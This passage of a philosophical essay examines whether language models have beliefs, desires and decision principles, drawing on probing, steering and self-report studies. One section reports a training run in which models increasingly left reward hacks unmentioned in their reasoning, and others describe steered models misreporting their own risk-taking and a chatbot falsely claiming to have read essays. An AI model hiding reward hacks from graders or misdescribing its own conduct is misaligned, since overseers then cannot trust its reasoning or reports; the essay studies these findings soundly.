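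Frankish's view that a single desire to play the chat game explains models' replies is hard to test, because the game's rules are so flexible. If any instruction can change the rules, almost any obedient answer is a good move. But the view does make some predictions, and at least one of them fails. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, promised donations biased the estimates of two leading models. A model that cared only about the maxims would have had no reason to bias its estimates in either direction when asked for accuracy. Other evidence supports Frankish. Models wrote no better when the prize was an outcome they ranked highly, as one would expect if the ranking were only more moves in the game.

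Frankish also considers a different game, predicting the next word, since this is what models learn to do in pretraining. He accepts that both interpretations could be correct, but he thinks the chat game interpretation is far more useful. To predict the Balzac answers from the word game, we would have to attribute to the chatbot detailed beliefs about which words follow which, and that would just redescribe its design.

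The two games also call for different behaviour from a model that has had only pretraining. The early GPT model that answered a request about the moon landing with another request produced a plausible continuation of a list of requests, but a useless reply. The word game describes this behaviour better, if any game does. Frankish says that later training improves a model's performance at the chat game, but in this case the chat game seems to be a good description only because of that training.

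### When the moves are no longer only words

Frankish's argument seems to apply to people too, since we could also interpret human speakers as wanting only to play the chat game. He replies that this might work if we looked only at what people say. But people's speech is connected with much other behaviour, whereas the chat game has no moves outside language. Someone who says they are thirsty also walks to the tap, and we have to attribute a desire for water to them to predict both.

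This was a fair description of ChatGPT 3.5. Many current models also search, edit files and spend money, and what they write as they work is connected with what they do. For example, a coding agent may report a failing test and then rewrite the function that caused the failure. The chat game can't explain the rewriting, so by Frankish's own standard it no longer fully explains how these models behave.

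Frankish could enlarge the game, so that the agent's single desire is to carry out whatever task the prompt sets. This would cover the coding agent, because the user asked for working code. The enlarged account would fail if agents regularly pursued goals that the prompt did not set and that matched what the same models say they want. Betley and colleagues found a small and uncertain example in their bitcoin experiment, where models kept trying longer to pay recipients they liked. Slama and colleagues found hardly any sign that preferences affected performance on unrelated tasks. So in principle tool use removes Frankish's reason for stopping at one desire, but the experiments so far give only weak grounds for adding many more.

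### Speaking without meaning to communicate

Frankish denies that chatbots want to communicate, but he still lets them say things. Some philosophers think that they can't do even that. In Grice's theory of meaning, which is separate from his maxims, a speaker who means something intends to affect the hearer, partly through the hearer's recognition of that very intention. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the resulting puzzle as three claims that can't all be true:

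- What chatbots output is meaningful.
- Utterances are meaningful only if communicative intentions lie behind them.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the first claim. If Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that her intention determines which, but that nothing does when a chatbot produces the same sentence. Readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words, and they can still learn from the result. For example, if someone asks which mammals can fly and the chatbot answers "a bat", they can learn something by taking the word to mean the animal.

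Part of their case against intentions in chatbots is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever meaning is relevant, but this is true only of the first step. As Stone and Stojnić explain, the network then uses the surrounding words to compute a new encoding for each occurrence, which can separate the two meanings.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language with the same grammar and word statistics as English but entirely different meanings. A model trained on it would be identical to one trained on English, so they conclude that the model can't be sensitive to meaning. But word statistics depend on meanings. If "bat" meant umbrella, people would write it more often near "rain", and the model would learn something different.

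Stone and Stojnić reject the second claim for people as well as chatbots. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" has produced the word "bat" without intending to. In another example, a doctor accidentally texts a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse carries out a test at four, the nurse has understood the words correctly, even though the doctor didn't mean to tell the nurse anything. Stone and Stojnić hold that an output is meaningful if it uses conventional words, has the right causal history and fits into the conversation. They add that critics of chatbots need this conclusion, because a meaningless string can't be false. ChatGPT's replies to the writer Amanda Guinzburg included the claim that it had read "every word" of essays it had never opened, and the natural complaint is that this claim was false.

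Stone and Stojnić's reasons for accepting the third claim are less convincing. They argue that training rewards a chatbot for producing particular texts, not for conveying a particular proposition, and that tools and written reasoning only make its intentions harder to identify. But we can't infer what a system aims at from what its training rewarded. Natural selection favored ancestors who had surviving offspring, yet people intend to communicate. An agent that noticed a misunderstanding and reworded its message until the other side understood would show the sensitivity to successful communication that they find missing. The models had many chances to do this in the block-building experiment, and the teams' slow progress suggests that they did not do it well.

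A third response is that users are playing along. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that the outputs are literally meaningless but holds that they are meaningful within a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character. His main example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator's secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. The creator called this delusional thinking, but Mallory compares her to someone who cries at a play without believing that anybody has died.

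Make-believe can also convey facts, as when we learn where an Italian town is by imagining the country as a boot. Mallory says we use a pocket calculator in the same way, since we "ask" it for a sum even though it doesn't know anything.

This account of the secretary is kinder and more plausible, and Mallory limits it to the chatbots of his time. But it is a theory of users, so it doesn't explain why a model's replies fit the maxims. It is also less convincing when a chatbot acts. If a travel agent's chatbot agrees to book a flight and then books it, the user has a real ticket even if the promise was make-believe.

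New names are a problem for the view that chatbots only pass on the meanings in their training text. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who helped lead the French Revolution, oversaw the Terror and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of text characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

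On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something with it. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the missing intention could come from the raters who helped to train the model, its developers, the user or the reader, and they find a counterexample in each case. For example, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the prompt. The simplest solution is that the model itself has beliefs, desires and intentions, which interpretationists can accept if those attitudes explain its behaviour well.

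Even if that is right, Frankish can accept it. The user asked for a new name, so inventing one is a good move in the chat game, and Frankish already allows chatbots any further desires that serve the game. The name "Marion Starlight" may be evidence that the model intended to refer to Robespierre, but not that it wanted to tell anybody about him. Stone and Stojnić's view could also make the intention to refer unnecessary, because they hold that the processes that produce language can coin a word without the speaker intending to.

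## Evidence from inside the model and from its explanations

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from what models wrote or did. The fourth test is whether a principle helps to produce a choice. Researchers can investigate this by examining and changing the numbers inside the network. They can also ask the model to explain its choice, which is easier, but the explanation is harder to trust.

### Reading a quantity and changing it

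A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token by a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple predictor that a researcher trains on these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each activation h by a fitted weight w and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A researcher could look for expected value by recording a model's activations for several hundred gambles, fitting a probe to estimate each gamble's expected value from those activations, and testing the probe on new gambles. If the probe does well, the activations contain enough information to work out expected value.

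Even if a probe can predict a gamble's expected value from the model's activations, the model may not use expected value to choose. Suppose the model always takes the largest prize, and every gamble in the experiment offers a 50% chance of a prize and otherwise nothing. The expected value is then half the prize, so a probe that detects the size of the prize predicts expected value perfectly. Varying the probabilities separately from the prizes would remove this problem. Even then, the model might compute expected values because they help it predict text about gambling, but choose in some other way.

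An intervention changes the activations and records what happens to the choice. In steering, the researcher adds a vector v, a fixed list of numbers, with a strength c:

new h = h + c × v

In ablation, the researcher removes the part of the activations that lies along a direction q of length one:

new h = h − (h · q) × q

If steering with a vector changes the model's choice, the vector can influence that choice. Ablating the vector's direction may also change the choice, because the model was relying on that direction or because removing it damaged something else.

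Showing that a model chooses by expected value requires a more exact result. Suppose a model prefers a sure 60 dollars to a 50% chance of 100, and a researcher has found a vector that appears to raise the chance of winning, as the model represents it, by 20 percentage points. If the model multiplies this chance by the prize, the gamble is now worth 70 dollars, so the model should prefer it to a sure 60 but not to a sure 80. A vector that only makes gambles more attractive could lead the model to gamble in both cases. The experiments on risk described below tested only whether a vector made risky choices more or less common.

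### Utilities that a probe can read

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' forced choices, then looked for those utilities inside open models. They gave a model one outcome at a time, such as "You receive a kayak", and recorded its activations. They used linear probes to predict the mean and variance of the outcome's utility from these activations, then checked how well the predicted utilities accounted for the model's choices between pairs of outcomes.

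The predictions were more accurate in later layers and in larger models. In the largest, predictions from the best layer were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that utility representations exist inside the models.

The model saw each outcome alone, so the probe could not have picked up the result of a comparison. When the model reads about a kayak, it therefore already represents something that predicts its later choice. This need not be a utility. It could be how pleasant an event is or how people usually write about it, since either would also separate a kayak from an asteroid impact. Larger models probably represent all these features better, so the improvement with size doesn't favour utility over the alternatives. A probe with thousands of weights can also memorise 500 outcomes, so the test is demanding only if the held-out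 pairs contain outcomes that the probe never saw in training.

Mazeika and colleagues left interventions on activations to future work, but they did fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. The model named its highest-utility option in 36.6% of open questions before the training and 30.0% after. They take this to mean that the model kept using its utilities. If utilities guided its answers to open questions, those answers should have changed along with its forced choices. But the model already agreed with the assembly on most pairs, so many of its top options may have stayed the same, and the rate was low even before training.

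### Steering choices between gambles

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) used a probe to intervene on a model's risk preferences. They first mapped the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model, among gambles with prizes of 0, 50 and 100 dollars. The model chose between two gambles. The researchers kept the chosen gamble, replaced the other with a random new one, and asked again, for 3,000 choices in all. They did not include earlier choices in the prompt.

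Gambles that the model likes survive longer in this procedure. If it chooses gamble x over gamble y with probability

P(x over y) = π(x) / (π(x) + π(y))

then, in the long run, each gamble appears among the winners in proportion to its π. A gamble that beats another three times out of four, for example, appears three times as often.

Zhu and colleagues then asked the model to say in one word how much each gamble appealed to it, and recorded its activations. They trained a linear probe to predict a gamble's value on the map and used the probe's weights as a steering vector. They tested the vector on four choices, such as an 80% chance of 4,000 dollars against a sure 3,000, and a 5% chance of 100 dollars against a sure 5, each with gains and with losses. Adding the vector moved the model towards the risky option, and subtracting it moved it towards the safe one. A vector built from the difference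 between words like "danger" and words like "safety" had little effect on these choices, so the shift was not simply the result of adding any vector of that size.

The same method also changed how risky the model rated 150 real activities and how it completed sentences about them. With the vector added, the model called stealing a cable television connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. The probe had learned to predict which gambles the model liked, so the vector may represent how appealing something is more than an attitude to risk, which would explain why it made theft sound milder. Steering worked best at layer 39 for choices and at layer 8 for ratings. Zhu and colleagues compare this to people, who perceive before they decide, but the difference in layers could also mean that the two effects depend on different quantities.

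The map of preferences also allowed a test of fit. If 0 dollars has a utility of 0 and 100 dollars a utility of 1, the expected utility of a gamble is

EU = p(100) + u(50) × p(50)

For a chooser with square-root utility, u(50) is 0.71 on a scale where u(0) is 0 and u(100) is 1. A gain of 7.1 percentage points in the chance of 100 dollars therefore always offsets a loss of ten points in the chance of 50, whatever the rest of the gamble looks like. On a triangular map of all the gambles, gambles of equal value form straight, parallel lines. Under prospect theory, the lines fan out because the chooser weights probabilities in a distorted way.

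Gemma's map resembled neither pattern. Zhu and colleagues made this comparison by eye, using a single set of prospect-theory parameters, so it is weaker evidence than a statistical test. It also covers only one small model from 2024. But it illustrates how the four tests can give different results, because a direction inside Gemma influences its risky choices even though neither standard theory describes those choices.

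### Steering choices and self-descriptions separately

If a single attitude to risk shaped both a model's behavior and its self-descriptions, a vector that changed one should change the other. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model chose how many cards to turn over in one task and how far to inflate a balloon in another, and going too far risked a loss. It also answered one questionnaire about personality and another about willingness to take risks.

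Kocielnik and colleagues built steering vectors from four kinds of material and compared their effects with those of random vectors of the same size. The table gives the median effects in standard deviations of the random vectors' effects. The researchers counted an effect as real only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-descriptions |
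|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

When a model was steered with a vector built from a description of a risk-taker, it described itself as one but took hardly any more risk. Vectors built from the model's own choices changed how much risk it took but had little effect on how it described itself. The first result agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that a vector built from words about danger hardly affected choices.

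Only the vectors built from instructions seemed to affect both, and part of this apparent effect came from surface features of the instructions. For example, "Flip as many cards as possible" also favours large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues identified twelve directions for such features and removed them from the vectors. This left 32% of the instruction vectors' effect on choices, compared with 74% for the vectors built from the model's own choices.

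Even the vectors that strongly affected choices did not represent a general attitude to risk. A vector built from choices in one task kept only 7% of its effect in the other. If a single utility function for winnings had produced the choices in both tasks, the vector should have kept more of its effect.

The study also shows why ablation is hard to interpret. When the researchers removed the twelve surface directions from the model's activations, steering had almost no effect on the questionnaire answers, while removing random directions made no difference. But the ablation also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may just have damaged their ability to give a numerical answer.

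Finally, Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that affects choices with one that affects self-descriptions, giving them opposite signs. Depending on the model, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases. A model can thus describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risks. The experiment required access to the models' activations, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does in ordinary use.

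### Asking a model for its decision weights

Models' self-descriptions may be more accurate when they concern a particular kind of decision. Researchers can check these descriptions by training a preference into a model, so that they know the right answer. Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models on risk-seeking or risk-averse choices and found that the models then described themselves accordingly. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to numerical weights.

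They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary shoppers. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and the shopper took the option with the higher score:

score = Σ weight × attribute

The training data contained 50 choices per shopper but never the weights, and a shopper's preferences couldn't be flagged by name; Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. The researchers had the trained model make 50 new choices per shopper and estimated its weights from them. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They then trained the models on accurate reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlations between the reported and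 estimated weights.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the training data and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights used by the trained model and reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Guessing from common sense cannot explain the accurate reports, because the original models failed. The models also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier answers, because choices and reports came from separate conversations. For 100 new shoppers whose weights had not been trained, the training on reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

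A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and one of 0.75 means about 56%. Some of the remaining variation probably comes from estimating five weights from only 50 choices. A more basic limitation is that the question was based on the assumption that the model adds up weighted scores. The model had to report five weights, so it could not answer that it chose in some other way, and a statistical fit will produce five weights however the choices were made. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can report how much each attribute influences its choices, not whether it adds up weighted scores.

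Plunkett and colleagues also take no position on whether the models introspected. Training on choices may have produced matching reports as a side effect. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, a 2025 paper on models' descriptions of trained-in behaviour, a single steering vector was enough to produce such descriptions, for example of writing insecure code. An accurate report can be useful whatever its origin. But if its accuracy depends on how the preference got into the model, accuracy in one case is weak evidence of accuracy in another. This dependence may explain why fine-tuning changed self-descriptions along with choices, while steering from choices did not in the work of Kocielnik and colleagues. They suggest that training can strengthen an otherwise weak connection.

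### When reasoning stops mentioning shortcuts

Unlike these reports, written reasoning comes before the answer, and the answer can depend on it. The reasoning can still omit factors that influenced the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several studies in which models' explanations systematically failed to describe the factors behind their decisions.

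Training can make such omissions more common. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) includes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, or ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, also affected the model's written reasoning. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the decline.

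The run was not part of any production model's training, and even at its end the model mentioned most hacks in its reasoning. But by then, the absence of a mention was weaker evidence that the model hadn't hacked. If a model hacks half of its tasks, never mentions a hack it hasn't used, and leaves 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned, a solution with no hack mentioned has about a 10% chance of being a hack. If it leaves 36.4% unmentioned, the chance is about 27%.

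The same pressure could affect what models say about their principles. If graders see the reasoning and prefer answers that cite expected value, training will make models cite it more often, whether or not their choices depend on it.

### What "I maximise expected value" is worth

A stated principle is evidence to the extent that models that follow it are more likely to state it than models that don't. Suppose that 95% of models that maximise expected value would say so when asked, and that 80% of other models would too, because it sounds rational. A researcher who thought there was a 50% chance that a model maximises expected value should raise that only to 54% after the model says it does. If just 10% of other models would say so, the researcher should raise it to 90%. A general self-description, given in a separate conversation by a model that nobody has checked, is probably closer to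 the first case.

A model's statement of the rule it follows is stronger evidence when researchers have compared the same model's reports with its choices in similar decisions, as Plunkett and colleagues did. It is also stronger if training has not rewarded or penalised what the model writes about its reasons. The statement must also predict choices on which the rival rules disagree. If a model says it maximises expected value, meaning expected money, and then takes a 50% chance of 100 dollars over a sure 60, its account of that choice is false.

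A calculation written before the answer is better evidence than a reason given afterwards, but it isn't sufficient. Many older models in the Rethink Priorities experiments calculated the expected values and then chose on the basis of the story. A researcher can test whether the answer depends on the calculation by editing the reasoning text. If the model values a 50% chance of 100 dollars at 50, the researcher can change that figure to 70 and let the model continue. A switch from a sure 60 dollars to the gamble would show that the answer depends on the number. If the model still chose the sure option when it was 80 dollars, that would show that the answer depends on how the two values compare. This test is also an intervention, but it requires control over only the reasoning text and no access to the activations.

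A model that ignores the altered figure may have noticed the mistake, or may have done such a simple sum without writing it down. The test is therefore more informative for calculations too long to do in one pass through the network. Some newer designs may make it harder to tell which calculations those are. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", which allows it to work outside the usual sequential reasoning. When a model can compute more without writing, its written calculation is weaker evidence of how it chose.

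## When a principle may be attributed, and to what

An experiment can show that a model has a belief, a desire or a principle only if we know what having one involves. Lederman and Mahowald define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. If interpretationism is right, some behavioural experiments on language models are already evidence of beliefs and desires, whatever happens inside the network.

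### The interpretationist argument

Applied to language models, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.
2. In some domains, a hypothesis of this kind predicts the actions of some language models well enough.
3. Therefore, in those domains, those models have those beliefs and desires.

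Dennett predicts a system's behavior by starting from the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes him as saying that any system we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Suppose a coding agent has read an error log that traces a fault to a file called dates.py. We assume that the agent believes the log and wants to fix the fault, so we predict that it will open dates.py. We would make the same prediction if the log were wrong and the fault were in another file, because the prediction depends on what the agent believes about the fault.

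Donald Davidson considered an interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language. The interpreter has to work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together, and can do so only by assuming that most of the beliefs are true. He held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes.

In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism to ChatGPT. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Goldstein and Lederman look for a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires that accurately predicts a wide range of behaviour and is practical to use. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein argues that beliefs exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, just as tectonic plates exist if they are part of the best theory of geology. He therefore rejects the label "as if". On his view, a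 description in terms of beliefs and desires is simply true if it belongs to the best theory.

The blog's author replied that geologists infer that tectonic plates exist because plates would cause what they observe. But some useful items in a theory cause nothing. The average family with 1.8 children may help a planner predict housing demand, but no such family exists. Interpretationists need a reason to think that beliefs are more like plates than like the average family.

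### How good the prediction has to be

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes Dennett's requirement that a system be "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. This requirement rules out relying on a single lucky prediction but sets no threshold. Smolin and Wilder used one number per case to put a capable model's decisions in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Giving people the same questions would provide a useful comparison, since nobody doubts that people have beliefs. If the method predicted people no better, it would be hard to argue that its predictions were too poor to attribute beliefs to the models.

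Accurate prediction alone doesn't justify an attribution. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires can rationalise any behaviour. For example, if a model recommends kidney screening only for the healthiest patients, an interpreter could say that it wants to waste money or that it believes healthy kidneys are diseased. Wilder therefore thinks that an interpreter needs a standard for what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. Here the patients' records supply that standard, and they rule out the belief that healthy kidneys are diseased. They don't rule out the desire to waste money, so the interpreter also has to limit which desires to attribute, for example by starting from what the user asked for.

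The hypothesis must also do better than other descriptions. We could predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room to be 20 degrees and believes that it is 18. Dennett requires that no simpler method would do as well. This excludes the thermostat, because we understand it at least as well from its wiring. Not all interpretationists want to exclude simple systems. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism is compatible with very simple creatures having beliefs and desires, and that it doesn't require consciousness or intelligence.

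For language models, training often provides a competing explanation of their behavior. *Tools agents and sycophantic things*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of sycophancy, in which a model systematically agrees with the user. We could say that the model wants to please the user, or that it has a habit of agreeing because training rewarded it. These descriptions make different predictions about a user who states a false view and adds that nothing pleases them more than being corrected. A model that wanted to please would correct them, while one with a habit of agreeing would agree with the false view.

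Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use the same strategy in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* to separate conditioned responses from reasoned ones. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may seem to be deceiving its owner about needing the toilet. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Describing the dog as having beliefs about its owner is useful only if the description predicts what the dog does when the owner's beliefs change.

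*How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (DeVita, 2026) proposes describing models without psychological terms. It defines a model's state as a relation between a query, a base of information and an output. Adding an estimate of certainty gives something like a belief, and adding an order of priority among possible outputs gives something like a desire. But an interpreter who knew the certainties and the order of priority would make much the same predictions as one who spoke of beliefs and desires. The proposal therefore seems to rename the same states more than it offers a competing theory, and an interpretationist can accept it.

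### Unstable behaviour

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think instability is potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. If small changes to a prompt change what a model does, its actions are hard to see as means to one set of goals. For example, models' preferences shift between a bare question and a school essay.

They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a different agent. The agent in a conversation about chess has the goal of winning and no interest in poetry, even if the same model wrote poems the day before. Goldstein also takes this view in his blog comment. This reply removes the conflict between conversations, but it leaves much less evidence about each agent. If a conversation consists of one forced choice between "A" and "B", almost any beliefs and desires would fit that choice.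 Most of the preference experiments pooled thousands of such conversations, so on this view the utilities they fitted describe a population of short-lived agents.

The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says whatever serves it. Differences in what it says would then be evidence that it is lying, not that it lacks beliefs. This reply has the same weakness as Frankish's chat game, because almost any helpful answer could be an attempt to please. To test it, a researcher would have to determine what pleases a particular user before seeing the model's answer.

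Chalmers is less worried about instability. He argues that an interpreter can attribute many beliefs and desires to a model if a core of its behaviour is consistent, even if it has none in the domains where it is inconsistent. On this view, a model could believe that a patient is probably ill if its answers about that patient agree, but have no preference between two countries if its choices between them depend on the format of the question.

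### Whether something inside has to represent the belief

Representationalists reject the first premise of the argument. On their view, believing that it is raining requires an internal state that represents rain and has the right effects on the rest of the system, such as leading it to take an umbrella. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote an estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some form of this view. Unlike interpretationists, representationalists can't attribute a belief to a model that behaves as if it had one but relies on a collection of unconnected shortcuts.

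*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. A researcher could apply them to a signal that seems to mark sentences as true or false.

| Requirement | What the signal must do | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mark sentences correctly where the model should know the answer | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as false |
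| Coherence | Respect logic and ignore rewording | It marks both "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" as true |
| Uniformity | Work in the same way in different subjects | It works for cities but not for numbers |
| Use | Help to determine what the model writes | Changing it makes no difference to the answers |

Accuracy is a weak test by itself. Earlier researchers had trained probes that seemed to distinguish true from false sentences using a model's activations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because a signal for what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as a signal for truth.

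Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models because they think behaviour is weaker evidence about a model than about a person, partly because researchers can't use money to motivate a model. They don't claim that every belief needs an internal representation. They also wrote that language models didn't plan far ahead, which is no longer true of agents that carry out long programming jobs. Goldstein and Levinstein's later paper describes such agents as setting subgoals, running tests and changing their plans when something fails. These agents give interpretationists much more behaviour to work with than a questionnaire does.

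A small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello illustrates how a model could meet the use requirement. A probe of its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. As with a probe for expected value, the model may not use the information the probe extracts, so Goldstein and Levinstein, in the 2024 version of their paper, also call for an intervention. If the model does use that information, changing its activations to represent a white square as black should lead it to propose moves that suit the altered board.

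But researchers can't identify beliefs from activations alone. Chalmers, whom DeVita quotes, gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. It could be representing an instruction to kill humans or not to kill them, and the same content could be a goal, a prediction or a supposition. These states differ in what they lead the system to do. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* (2026) likewise argues that tools for examining a model's internals can't identify its beliefs, desires and intentions without behavioural evidence. Representationalism therefore adds a requirement to interpretationism, but the behavioural experiments are still needed.

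### Role-play

Murray Shanahan and others have described a language model as a simulator that can play a huge number of characters. An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want to kill the king of Scotland. Similarly, when a model writes that it would rather save a life than receive a million dollars, that preference may be only the character's.

This objection is about who has the beliefs and desires. Attributing them can still help us predict behavior. To predict Macbeth's next move, we need to know what Macbeth wants, even if the actor doesn't want it. We can easily attribute other desires to the actor, who has a life offstage, with a family and a salary. We would need similar evidence to say that a model has desires of its own behind its characters. For example, it might pursue the same goal whether it is playing a doctor, a villain or an assistant, even when this makes it play each role less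 well.

Smith and colleagues found that models treat some roles differently from others. One prompt made Gemini 2.5 Pro a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. The model wrote the scene like a novelist, even describing the agent's posture. When it was told to stop role-playing and describe itself after prompts like this one, it almost always said it was Gemini. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, the researchers found it very hard to make it drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect, so obedience to the system prompt doesn't fully explain the result.

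An interpretationist can describe these cases differently. In the scene with the President, the simplest hypothesis is that the model believes it is writing fiction and wants to write it well. On that hypothesis, its statement that the documents are safe is no more a lie than an actor's line. In the Qwen case, it may be simpler to say that the model believes it is Qwen. The request to stop role-playing suggests that there was a role to drop, so it may have prompted the model to see the scene as fiction for the first time.

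The comparison with an actor works less well for the helpful assistant that most users meet. Training makes this character the default, and its decisions have real effects when it has tools. If a company's purchasing assistant orders 500 chairs, the company receives 500 chairs. To predict the next order, the company needs to know what the assistant is trying to achieve. Any separate desires the simulator had would matter only if they sometimes changed the order.

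### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

Chalmers offers a way to use this vocabulary without settling whether models really have beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if an interpreter can make sense of its behaviour, and predict more of it, by treating it as believing that it is raining. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. Congdon (2025) notes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that interpretationists define belief in exactly these words. They offer the definition as a theory of what belief is, while Chalmers only stipulates what "quasi-belief" means.

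The stipulation lets people discuss practical questions without first agreeing on a theory of mind. A programmer can ask whether a coding agent quasi-believes that it is working on a Linux machine, since that affects which commands it will use. The stipulation doesn't settle whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs, whether the agent is conscious or whether anything matters to it. It also doesn't settle how well an interpretation has to predict behavior, so the points above about accuracy and rival descriptions still apply.

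One of DeVita's two complaints is that interpretationism attributes too much, because it allows us to say that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the flat. This is much less of a problem for a stipulation than for a theory of belief. Someone who says that the vacuum cleaner has a quasi-desire claims only that this way of speaking predicts where it will go, although there is a danger that readers will forget the "quasi-" and take the claim to be about a real desire.

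The other complaint is that explanations in terms of quasi-beliefs are hollow. This is fair when the only evidence for the quasi-belief is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If we say a model quasi-believes a patient is ill only because it recommends a test, the quasi-belief doesn't explain the recommendation. But if we infer the quasi-belief from the model's stated probability and use it to predict whether the model will accept a bet, recommend a test and apply a threshold, we learn something about how its answers are connected, though not what connects them inside the model.

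### Weights, conversations and characters

So far we have attributed beliefs to "the model", but one model can be in thousands of conversations at once, running on many machines and playing different characters. Chalmers gives five conditions for what we are talking to. It should process what we write and produce the replies, last through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires, have the beliefs and desires it appears to have, and be a single unified system.

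In the abstract for his talk at the Simons Foundation, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers concludes that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, which he calls threads. A thread continues even if a company switches to another model mid-conversation. He rejects the idea that we talk to the model itself, meaning the function that the trained weights define, because that function is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts. He also rejects the idea that we talk to the hardware, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can work on many conversations at the same time.

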